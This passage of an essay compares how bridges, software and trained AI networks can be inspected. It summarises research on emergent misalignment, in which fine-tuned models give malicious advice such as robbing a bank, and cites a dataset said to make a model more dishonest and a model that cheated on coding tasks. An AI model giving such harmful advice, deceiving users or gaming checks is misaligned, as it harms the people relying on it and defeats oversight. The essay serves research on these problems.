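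FIGG already had a warning in its own files, a model of the finished bridge that gave a sliding force of about 8,900 kN at this joint. The designers used the lower results from other models, and the NTSB found no recorded reason for the choice. The calculations were also least detailed for the construction stage when the bridge fell, so the Highway Administration couldn't identify exactly where the low figure came from.

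Florida required an outside firm to verify the design of any bridge this unusual. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices until the state's transport department objected. The engineering firm Louis Berger then offered to review the design for $110,000 in ten weeks. Other firms bid less, and Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

Its engineer modelled the finished bridge as a whole and checked the forces within the members, but not the joints between them or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the designers hadn't agreed to the time and money. In February 2017 the firm nonetheless certified that it had verified the plans for the main structure and that they met the requirements. The firm wasn't qualified for this type of work, but the department's website had mistakenly listed it as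 qualified.

People had another chance to check the design when cracks appeared at the joint 19 days before the collapse, as soon as the span had to support its own weight. The firms on site photographed and measured the cracks and asked FIGG what to do. FIGG's engineer in charge repeatedly answered that they were not a safety concern. He planned a repair without having anyone outside the firm check it, and the bridge fell while workers were making the repair, with traffic waiting underneath.

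At the Hyatt, investigators had no calculations to examine. In Miami, they had enough to find both errors, but the people who could have used that record before the collapse didn't. A certificate that listed the joints and stages as unchecked would have been more useful than one that certified everything. Still, people study these two cases because the structures fell. Nobody writes a 150-page report when a reviewer finds a missing steel bar and the designer adds it, so collapses are a poor guide to how often independent checks succeed.

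### The Sunday night shift

Software developers usually keep the code, comments beside it, and a history of every change with a short message from whoever made it. Many also keep automated tests, discussions between whoever made a change and its reviewers, and some design documents. Together these can contain far more text than the records for a small bridge.

Suppose an employee at the payroll firm works from ten on Sunday night until six on Monday morning. The overtime rule applies week by week, so the programmer has to decide which week the shift belongs to. The decision might take up one line:

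```
week = week_containing(shift.start)
```

Someone new to the code can see that the whole shift counts towards the week it began in. But the programmer might have chosen this because the staff agreement requires it, because the old time clock recorded only starting times, or because it was the first thing that came to mind. The pension report may also rely on this rule without anyone having written that down. If it does, someone who later splits shifts at midnight to correct the overtime could introduce errors into the pension report.

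David Parnas and Paul Clements proposed a remedy in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). They accepted that nobody designs software in an orderly way, starting from complete requirements and deriving each decision from earlier ones. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts late, and people make mistakes. Parnas and Clements still wanted designers to write the documents that an orderly process would have produced, and to correct them whenever a decision changed. They compared this to the way mathematicians publish a tidy proof and leave out the failed attempts that led to it.

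Their documents would include the requirements, the division of the program into parts, and what each part may assume about the others. They also wanted to record which alternatives the designers had rejected and why. In the night-shift example, a stranger could learn from these documents that the rule came from the staff agreement, that somebody had considered splitting shifts at midnight, and that the pension report relied on the rule. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to passing the stranger test, as long as somebody keeps the documents up to date.

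However, tidying a design record can hide how a decision was made. Investigators in Miami wanted to know why FIGG had picked the lower figure, and a document rewritten to look rational might have hidden that there was a choice. The tidy account is better for a reviewer, but an investigator also needs the untidy one. Software teams are well placed to supply both, because the history of changes keeps mistakes and abandoned approaches with almost no extra work.

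Jack Reeves, an American programmer, thought developers were wrong about which of their documents was the design. In *What Is Software Design?* (1992), he argued that engineers design by producing documents complete enough for someone else to build from. The only software document that qualifies is the source code, since a compiler can build the program from it without making any design decisions. Building software therefore costs almost nothing, and writing code, testing and debugging are all part of design. Peter Naur had said something similar at Garmisch.

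On Reeves's persuasive account of which activity counts as design, source code corresponds to a bridge's drawings. The Hyatt's drawings were complete enough to build from but gave no reason for the single long rod. Reeves himself thought developers needed other documents for facts about the problem that never reach the code, and for aspects of the design that are hard to extract from it. On the stranger test, code does better at showing what a change will break than why the code is there. If somebody has written a test for the pension report, running it after changing the night-shift rule will reveal the damage at once.

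Naur came to doubt that any document could fully convey a program's design. *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that programmers mainly build a theory in their minds, an understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to fit new demands into it. Naur described a group that took over a compiler with full documentation and advice from its original developers. The newcomers repeatedly proposed additions that ignored what the existing structure already made possible, and the original developers immediately saw simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that guidance, Naur found the original structure still visible but buried under patches.

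Naur's answer to the stranger test is therefore that a stranger has to ask someone who knows the program. A couple of cases from his own experience can't show that documents always fail, and the compiler's documents may have left out what their readers needed. Bridge engineers face the same problem, though. Sibly and Walker thought designers had forgotten the limits of their methods, even though earlier engineers' books were presumably still available. An inspector who takes Naur seriously would read the documents and then interview the people who wrote the program.

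In 2001, seventeen software developers met at a Utah ski resort and wrote the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*. They valued "working software over comprehensive documentation", though they agreed that documentation had some value. They also thought conversation was the best way to share information within a team. These preferences make sense if requirements change every week and nobody reads the specification. They also fit Naur's view, because people who work together can maintain a shared understanding.

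A stranger can see from the working software what happens to the Sunday shift today, but has to ask someone why. Once the person who knows leaves, the explanation may be lost, as Kang and Shaw described. Michael Nygard, a programmer sympathetic to agile methods, suggested a compromise in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). For each important decision, the team writes a page or two on the circumstances, the decision and its consequences. One such page would have covered the night shift. If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the old page and marks it as replaced.

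### How developers use documentation

In *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (2003), Timothy Lethbridge, Janice Singer and Andrew Forward combined three studies of how developers used and updated their documents. They confirmed that developers usually don't update documents as promptly or completely as their managers want. But developers still found many out-of-date documents useful. A description of a program's main parts, for example, may stay roughly right for years after its details have gone wrong.

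A roughly correct document is good enough for someone looking for the part of a program that calculates overtime, but it is a poor basis for an independent check. An engineer who had the Hyatt's original drawings and didn't know about the second rod would have checked a different structure from the one that was built.

Thomas LaToza, Gina Venolia and Robert DeLine conducted two surveys and eleven interviews at Microsoft for *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006). About two-thirds of the developers they surveyed said that understanding the reason behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Developers recovered the reasons by exploring the code and interrupting colleagues. They then usually kept the answer in their heads, so the next person had to start again.

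The study took place at one large company twenty years ago, and developers now have better tools for searching old changes and discussions. Even so, it supports Naur's account of how developers work. It doesn't show that they have to work that way, since the Microsoft developers relied on one another's memories partly because nobody had written the answers down after finding them.

### Tracing aircraft software

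Developers of aircraft software have to write down much more. Regulators generally accept DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that such software is fit to fly. The standard sorts software into five levels by what could happen if it failed, from Level A (a catastrophe) to Level E (no effect on safety). Developers have to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. At Level A, people who didn't do the work must check that it meets 30 of the objectives.

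The central requirement is *traceability*. Developers start from what the aircraft needs, write requirements for the software, break these into more detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They must be able to follow the links in both directions. Every requirement leads to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. If the payroll firm worked this way, part of its record might look like this:

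| Record | Entry for the Sunday night shift |
|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Staff agreement, clause 9 |
| Requirement 14 | Count a whole shift towards the week in which it starts |
| Code | The line that sets `week` |
| Test 14a | Sunday 22:00 to Monday 06:00 adds eight hours to the first week |
| Also relies on this rule | Pension report, requirement 31 |

A stranger who wants to split shifts at midnight can now see that the change would conflict with the staff agreement and affect the pension report. Code that can't be traced to a requirement also stands out, and somebody has to justify or remove it.

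Sometimes developers add a requirement that doesn't come from the aircraft's needs, perhaps because the chosen processor forces them to read a sensor at a certain rate. DO-178C calls this a *derived requirement*. Developers must give a reason for it and pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole aircraft. The Hyatt's second rod was something like a derived requirement. It came from the way the builders wanted to assemble the walkways, and nobody passed it to anyone who would ask how it affected the load.

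Traceability can't show that the original requirement was right. The software on the airliner that overran a wet runway in 1993 relied on wheel speed, and perfect links could have connected that code to a matching requirement and a successful test. People can at least use such links to find the requirement they need to question.

A team can also meet the standard by filling in the links just before an audit, and the standard demands far more work than the candle shop's website needs. DO-178C is better evidence that software teams can keep the kind of design record bridge engineers value, and that they do so when regulators require it and the product can kill people. Most software is far less dangerous than Level A software, so its developers don't have those reasons to keep one.

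### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI systems have changed who writes the code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and it sells Claude. The figure also counts only who produced the text, so it would be the same whether an engineer had settled every important decision before Claude wrote a line or had asked for a feature and accepted whatever came back.

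The port of Bun shows the scale more clearly. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, outside a web browser. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language or for another kind of machine. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used AI systems to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That engineer would have had only 1.8 seconds per line, even reading day and night for all 11 days. At a more plausible 300 lines an hour, reading the code once would take about 1,785 hours, or 45 weeks of full-time work. The supervisor must therefore have relied mostly on other evidence, such as tests and samples of the code.

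That can be reasonable for a port. The old program works as a detailed specification, so developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The old code also contains any reasons its authors wrote in comments. These advantages make a port an unusually favourable case. Someone who asks an AI system for a new payroll program has no old version to compare it with, and may not realise that anyone needs to decide about Sunday night shifts.

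Even a port involves new choices. Two programs can give the same results while storing their data differently or dividing the work differently among their parts. A stranger can't learn from comparing their outputs why the new version is arranged as it is, or which part will fail if somebody rearranges it.

When an AI system writes code, it often leaves plenty of raw material for a record, including people's instructions, its replies, the changes it made and the tests it ran. If the developers keep this material, an investigator might learn more from it than from the files of many human teams. An AI system can also write, in minutes, the kind of documents Parnas and Clements wanted and update them after every change, so the old excuse that documentation takes too long is now much weaker.

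An explanation can be fluent and still be wrong. If somebody asks an AI system why the payroll program counts a night shift towards the week in which it starts, the system may answer that employment law requires this, because that is a plausible reason for such a rule. Human programmers also invent reasons for old decisions. In both cases, the remedy is to record reasons that a stranger can check, such as "Clause 9 of the staff agreement", which the reader can look up.

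It is less clear who understands the program. In Naur's view, the text was always secondary to the programmers' understanding, which they acquired by writing the code. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this idea in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) by asking 52 developers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The group with the assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

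In the experiment, some of the developers who asked the assistant for explanations did well on the quiz, so using AI doesn't have to prevent understanding. The experiment also measured only what people had learned from one short exercise, so it can't show what a supervisor knows about a program after years of working on it. Sumner created Bun and presumably understood its structure long before an AI system ported it, but the next person to supervise such a port may not have written the original.

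An AI system can also answer questions about code that no person has read, which Naur didn't anticipate. Developers may come to rely on it as the colleagues at Microsoft relied on one another. Its answers would help with everyday changes, but they are a weak independent check if the same system wrote the code, the tests and the explanation. Even Knight and Leveson's students, who worked separately, made some of the same mistakes.

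A supervising engineer who can't read everything can still write down what was read, what the tests covered and which decisions a person made. Louis Berger's certificate in Miami would have been far more useful with a list like that, which would have taken about a page.

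## What changes when a system is trained instead of written

The engineer who supervised the port of Bun couldn't have read all 535,496 lines in 11 days, but someone could read them in 45 weeks and work out what they do. Reading a trained network is much less useful, because it consists of billions of numerical weights and nobody decided what any particular one should be.

### What developers choose

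The smallest possible network has one weight. Suppose the payroll firm wants to recover an employee's hourly rate from an old payslip that shows 30 hours and £600. Its network multiplies the hours by the weight, which starts at 10, so it predicts £300. The developer chose to measure the error as the square of the difference between predicted and actual pay. The optimisation procedure calculates the slope, or how steeply the error changes as the weight changes, as 2 × 30 × (300 − 600) = −18,000. The slope is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. The procedure multiplies 18,000 by a step size of 0.0005 and raises the weight by the result, 9, to 19. The next two steps take it to 19.9 and then 19.99.

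Nobody typed in 20, but anyone can see that the weight is the hourly rate. Anyone can also predict the network's main fault, which is that it will calculate £900 for 45 hours because nothing in it can represent overtime.

The developers of a network that answers questions in ordinary language make similar choices on a much larger scale:

1. The *architecture* is the arrangement of the weights and the arithmetic that combines them with the input. Developers decide how many weights there are, often many billions.
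2. The *training data* is mostly text that developers collect and filter. Boyd Kane calculates in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025) that one person would need more than 85,000 years to read FineWeb, a popular collection of web text.
3. The *objective* is the score that training tries to improve. At first it usually measures how well the network predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Later the developers may reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.
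4. The *training procedure* includes the step size, the order of the data and when to stop.
5. *Behavioural guidelines* describe how the finished system should act, for example when it should refuse a request. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Developers can use such documents to write training examples and to judge answers.

The guidelines resemble a specification, and an inspector can compare a system's answers with them. But a compiler turns source code into a program that does what the code specifies, while training only makes answers that fit the guidelines more likely.

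Developers don't choose the weights or the mechanisms they form. If a network learns to add, nobody decided which weights would handle the carried digit, or whether the network would carry digits at all.

If developers recorded every document, setting and random number used in training, another team with enough computers could repeat the training and get the same weights, provided its machines rounded their arithmetic in the same way. The team would still have to run the network to find out what it does. A bridge designer can calculate a beam's sag from its depth without building the beam, but nobody has a comparable way to predict a large network's answer to a particular question from its training record.

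The record is still worth keeping. A stranger could learn from it why the developers left out a certain website, and could repeat the training with that website included. But the stranger would have to test the retrained system to find out what the change broke.

### Whether a trained network is software

Manheim (2024) argued in *AI Is Not Software* that people misunderstand AI systems when they think of them as software. Programmers write instructions, test them on cases chosen in advance, and edit them if a test fails. Developers of a trained network use training to set its numbers, find out afterwards what it can do, and usually change its behavior by training it further or rewording requests. He compared AI to wedding photographs, which people make and store with software but wouldn't call software.

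Several readers objected. One pointed out that running a network is executing code, including the part that picks random numbers. The same reader added that ordinary software can also behave randomly, confuse its developers or be written by another program. Developers can write repeatable tests for a network by using the same random numbers each time. Another reader thought the weights were data and the program that runs them was software, so the two together were software with an unusually large data file.

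A commenter called gjm changed Manheim's mind by objecting that calling an AI system software was rather like calling a person chemistry. In *Technologies and Terminology*, written with a lot of help from Abram Demski, Manheim conceded that he had misstated his case. He compared the step from software to AI with the step from hardware to software, and suggested calling AI "deepware".

The critics were right about the word, and an inspector can examine the program that runs the weights like any other program. Manheim's claim that nobody specifies what these systems should do was wrong, or is now out of date, because developers publish behavioural guidelines. But gjm's comparison supports the part of Manheim's argument that matters for inspection. An engineer who knows all of a network's arithmetic can't yet read its likely conduct from the weights, just as a doctor who knows all the chemistry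 can't read a patient's opinions from it.

Kane's essay, circulated on Hacker News as "Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI", is mostly about repairs. A programmer can usually find the lines that caused a fault, correct them and keep a test that will catch the fault if it returns. When a trained network gives a bad answer, developers can train it further until it stops giving that answer to the requests they try, but it may still give it to a request they didn't try. Kane admits that his claims about ordinary software are sweeping. Programmers introduce new faults while correcting old ones, as Littlewood and Strigini warned, and some faults appear only when several computers interact. Still, a programmer who has corrected the overtime rule can read the new line and see that it covers every employee.

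Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, explains the difference by contrasting *design* with *search*. Designers alternate between building something and reorganising it into parts, each with a description simple and accurate enough that people can use the part without knowing how it works inside. A search procedure tries candidates and keeps those that score well. Unless the score includes comprehensibility, nothing steers the search towards candidates that people can understand. Flint's example is a network trained to sort whole numbers. It might pass every test, but there would always be a longer list that nobody had tried. He wouldn't trust it with people's lives until he had taken it apart and understood the pieces.

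Design and search can overlap. The AI coding agents that jerf admires also do a kind of search, trying things until the checks pass, but they produce code that a person can read. A trained system is harder to inspect because training searches through weights, which have no readable parts unless somebody finds them afterwards.

### Six thousand answers about code

In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short course of extra training, known as *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the system about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

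According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear in two control conditions, training on secure code and training on insecure code framed as educational. The change therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its insecurity.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set, tested each resulting model with 44 questions and had another AI system grade the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal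 or unethical. They checked samples of the high-scoring answers by hand.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the system broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong. For code, the threshold was three-quarters.

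This is a hard test of the idea that a good record is enough. The change was small, its subject was narrow and the researchers knew every example in it. Someone could read all 6,000 answers about cars in five working weeks, at two minutes each, and still not expect the network to give advice on bank robbery. In the payroll program, moving the Sunday night shift could cause errors in the pension report, but a programmer could find the connection by searching for every use of `week`. No one knows how to do an equivalent search in the fine-tuned network.

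*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports a survey, with its plan registered in advance, in which experts also failed to predict the result. It offers a partial explanation. A network can learn to give only the narrow kind of bad answer, but the broadly misaligned version is more stable and more efficient, so training tends to produce it.

Later work has confirmed the effect but made its size harder to state reliably. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched one network between training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and keep it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the network misaligned again. This casts some doubt on a reassuring result from Wang and colleagues,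 who had used only 120 secure examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. The influence of answer length also makes misalignment harder to predict, because an inspector would be unlikely to think of checking it.

The measured rate also depends on the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of samples after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. Those figures can't be compared directly with Betley's 20 percent, because the questions and networks were different. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate changes with the grader and with the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. It also reports that two systems with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

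### Predicting average error

People who train networks do have a predictive model that works. *Scaling laws* are formulas that predict a network's average error from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 networks for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

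N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token on average. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss is 1.94. That is roughly the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to networks with at most about 16 billion weights, so this prediction went beyond the range they had tested. They still used their results to choose the size of a new network, Chinchilla, which outperformed one with four times as many weights.

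For *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the formula's published numbers fitted the data poorly. They also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their corrected version gives a loss of 1.97 for the same network instead of 1.94, a small change that left the method intact. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from networks trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing.

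This looks like engineering in Shaw's sense, since developers calculate a property of the system before they build it and use the result to decide what to build. But that property is average error, and inspectors care about how the system behaves. The formula would predict the same error for training on 6,000 secure programs as for training on 6,000 insecure ones of the same length, because its only inputs are N and D.

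An average can also hide rare but severe failures. If a network became 1,000 times less likely to produce the right token, but only at one place in every 100,000, its average loss would rise by about 0.00007, far less than the gap between the two versions of the formula. Similarly, someone who checked only the total load on the Hyatt's walkways would have missed the second rod.

### Predicting side effects from the data

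Since 2025, researchers have started to predict a system's conduct by examining the training data before anyone trains on it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each dataset would cause. The researchers did little better than guessing, while a leading AI system did much better. Ye and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that a dataset about business skills had made its deployed system Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

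In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the harder task of predicting whether a particular network, trained on a particular dataset, would show a clear increase in a fault such as deception or flattery. Leading AI systems that only read examples from the data did about as well as chance. Chen and colleagues then had an AI system rate how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and combined the ratings with past results in a statistical formula.

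| Who or what made the prediction | Task | Correct (guessing gives 50 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers (Ye and colleagues) | Recognise a behaviour that a dataset causes | 63 percent |
| A leading AI system (Ye and colleagues) | The same | 86 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly (Chen and colleagues) | Say whether a fault will clearly increase | 48.8 percent |
| Ratings combined by a formula (Chen and colleagues) | The same | 69.7 percent |

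A formula that is right 70 percent of the time would be far too unreliable for designing a bridge, but Chen and colleagues did test theirs on datasets and networks it had not been fitted to, including networks stronger than any used to fit it. Such tests begin to show where a predictive model stops working. Their forecasts concerned answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used these forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, multiple-choice results usually improved, but they saw no clear benefit in open conversations.

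A prediction can also get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that one unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2 percent of a network's responses. After training, it appeared in 63.4 percent. That is about 2.7 times the prediction, and an error that large in a beam's design would use up the whole safety factor of 2.1.

### Looking inside the network

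*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside trained networks. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is one of the field's better results because it connects something inside the network to a change in behavior.

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the activity in one layer of a network into separate *features*. Each feature tends to become active on texts that have something in common. The tool gave them 2.1 million features of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's activity before and after the bad training, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and tested the effect of artificially strengthening them. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment.

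They called the strongest one the "toxic persona", because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They think GPT-4o had learned about such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the character as well as teaching the advice. This would explain why training on answers about cars affected answers about money.

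The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four other networks and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by strengthening individual ones. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Kane had written that it was basically impossible to work out which data caused bad behaviour. This search at least gives developers somewhere to look, though finding a matching story doesn't prove that removing it would help.

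An engineer might compare the feature to a strain gauge on a finished beam. The gauge can reveal trouble before a crack is visible, but it can be attached only after the beam is made, and it measures only the spot where it is attached. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could easily recognise it, and they compared the network before and after a short period of training. They did find the feature more active in a network that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but still scored zero on the misalignment questions. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many other faults would leave the feature unchanged.

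### Proofs about the world outside

Some researchers would rather prove what an AI system can do to its surroundings than try to understand everything inside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A *world model* predicts how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. If the world model is right, a *verifier* proves that the system will meet the specification, or at least calculates a limit on the risk that it won't.

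Suppose a trained network controls the valve on a water tank. The world model predicts the water level from the valve's position and the flow rate. The specification requires that the tank never overflow, and the verifier rejects any setting it can't prove will meet that requirement. Nobody needs to know why the network chose a setting, because its makers only have to predict how the tank will behave, rather than what the network's weights will do.

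Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, so they can guarantee something about the world only as far as the symbols describe it. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps someone cause an epidemic, involve cells and human societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with perfect equations, people couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubted that a buyer could rely on a proof about a physical machine without repeated inspections to confirm that the machine still matched its description.

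Dickson's first objection is much the same as one Smith and Fetzer had raised about ordinary programs, and bridge designers address it with a safety margin. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow for uncertainty in the world model. Dickson's objections therefore count more against the word "guaranteed" than against the water tank proof itself. They are much stronger against a proof about a general-purpose assistant. To rule out emergent misalignment, someone would have to define harmful advice formally and predict what people would do after reading it.

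The work so far matches this division. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later gave Dalrymple a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which has funded mathematical languages and tools for writing world models and proofs. AI systems are getting better at writing formal proofs, which makes verification easier but doesn't supply a predictive model of human society. The published proofs don't yet come close to covering a general-purpose assistant.

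### The argument about alchemy

Machine-learning researchers argued about their lack of theory long before emergent misalignment was discovered. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won a prize at the field's main conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech they wrote together, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy.

He accepted that it worked. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, glass and dyes, but they also believed that they could turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care or for systems that influence elections. He and Recht described an engineer whose training runs broke after another team changed how a piece of software rounded numbers. The error rate rose from under 25 percent to about 99.97 percent. Rahimi also complained about *batch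 normalisation*, a popular way to speed up training. Researchers said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but he thought nobody had shown this.

Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, disagreed. He said useful artefacts have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought it was dangerous to criticise a field because its theory hadn't caught up with its practice. He said researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years for this sort of reason, even though the networks worked.

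The later history of batch normalisation partly supports both Rahimi and LeCun. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) that its success had little to do with internal covariate shift. Rahimi had been right to distrust the explanation, but engineers who used the technique had still trained better networks. With emergent misalignment, researchers observed the effect and then looked for a theory, which is the order LeCun described. His argument is a good reason to keep building and studying networks, but it is much less help to someone who has to decide, before there is a theory, whether to trust one with people's health.

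### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

One of Manheim's critics thought engineers already know how to deal with parts they can't fully trust. Every part has some chance of failing, this commenter wrote, so engineers add backups until the whole system is reliable enough. Tesla's Cybertruck, for example, has two steering motors, each with its own controller, network link and power supply. If each set fails on one drive in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one drive in 100 million.

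Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs showed that how much a backup program helps depends on whether it fails independently. Two copies of one network have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the other fail. Different networks may do better, but there are signs that they share weaknesses too. Vetter and colleagues found similar features behind misalignment in four networks, and Ye and colleagues found that many datasets had the same side effect on networks of different sizes and families.

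The commenter also suggested surrounding the network with ordinary software that limits what it can do. In a car, this software could apply the brakes if the network's confidence was low or the scene looked unlike anything in its training data. Manheim replied that this constrains an AI system without controlling it. He thought engineers should use the methods of systems engineering, but with a separate understanding of how AI systems fail.

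Constraining a trained system can still be enough for some jobs. The payroll firm could have a trained network read employees' emails about missing hours and propose corrections. An ordinary program would check each proposal against the time clock and block any change of more than £200 to an employee's weekly pay. That program would be small enough to prove correct, and then even a thoroughly misaligned network couldn't cost an employee more than £200 a week through its corrections. But if an employee asked the same network whether to take out a loan, the program couldn't check the answer, because there would be no record like the time clock to compare it with.

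## Whether missing models make inspection necessary or useless

A £200 limit can protect employees from a trained network's mistakes about their pay, but nothing similar protects someone who asks the network about a loan. If nobody can predict the network's advice, people might draw any of three conclusions:

1. Outsiders must examine the network, because its makers can't show the kind of calculations a bridge designer could.
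2. Examining it can't assure anyone that it is safe, because outsiders have nothing to calculate from either.
3. Nobody should rely on it where a mistake could do serious harm until somebody can predict what it will do.

Each conclusion needs a further premise. Outside inspection is worthwhile only if outsiders can find faults that the makers would miss or keep quiet about. It is useless for assurance only if nothing except a predictive model can justify confidence. Keeping the network out of serious uses makes sense only if the alternative is safer, and for a clinic with no doctor at night, the alternative may be no advice at all.

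People can accept more than one of these conclusions. An inspector might find a dangerous fault in one system and still be unable to show that another, with no known faults, is safe. Even under a ban, inspectors would have to check whether the clinic was using the network.

### One crash and six requests

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue that tests can't show that a trained network is safe, and that such systems therefore shouldn't act on their own in dangerous uses. They work in computer science and law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

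Regulators test a few cases to learn about the many they can't test. Stanovsky and colleagues think this works only when a *causal theory*, an account of what produces the outcome, connects the tested cases to the others. Their main example is crash testing, which American regulators do mostly at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). By Newton's second law, the force on a car is its mass multiplied by its deceleration. A slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 35 miles an hour should protect them at every lower speed.

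Stanovsky and colleagues describe drug trials in a similar way. If a patient's weight affects how a drug works, researchers should include patients of different weights, and can then expect later patients to respond like trial patients of similar weight. They accept that the theory can be incomplete, since approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, and ask only that regulators use the best causal theory available. They think no such theory is available for trained networks.

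To show what could go wrong, they imagine a talking toy that has to refuse children's dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests. Three count as dangerous: one for help building a bomb, one for help with a play about bomb building, and one for help with a recipe for "explosive bomb cakes". The other three, about a tent, a school play and a chocolate cake, count as safe. The word "help" appears in all the dangerous requests and none of the safe ones, so a network could get full marks by refusing any request that contains it. It would then refuse to help with spelling homework but would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb".

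Trained networks do take such shortcuts. Stanovsky and colleagues cite one that tended to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a", and another that treated all sports pictures as tennis. They argue that an inspector couldn't rule out these shortcuts even with full disclosure of the training data and the architecture.

### Whether slower crashes are always safer

The claim about speed is roughly right if the same car hits the same barrier in the same way. A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 20 miles an hour it has about a third of the energy it has at 35.

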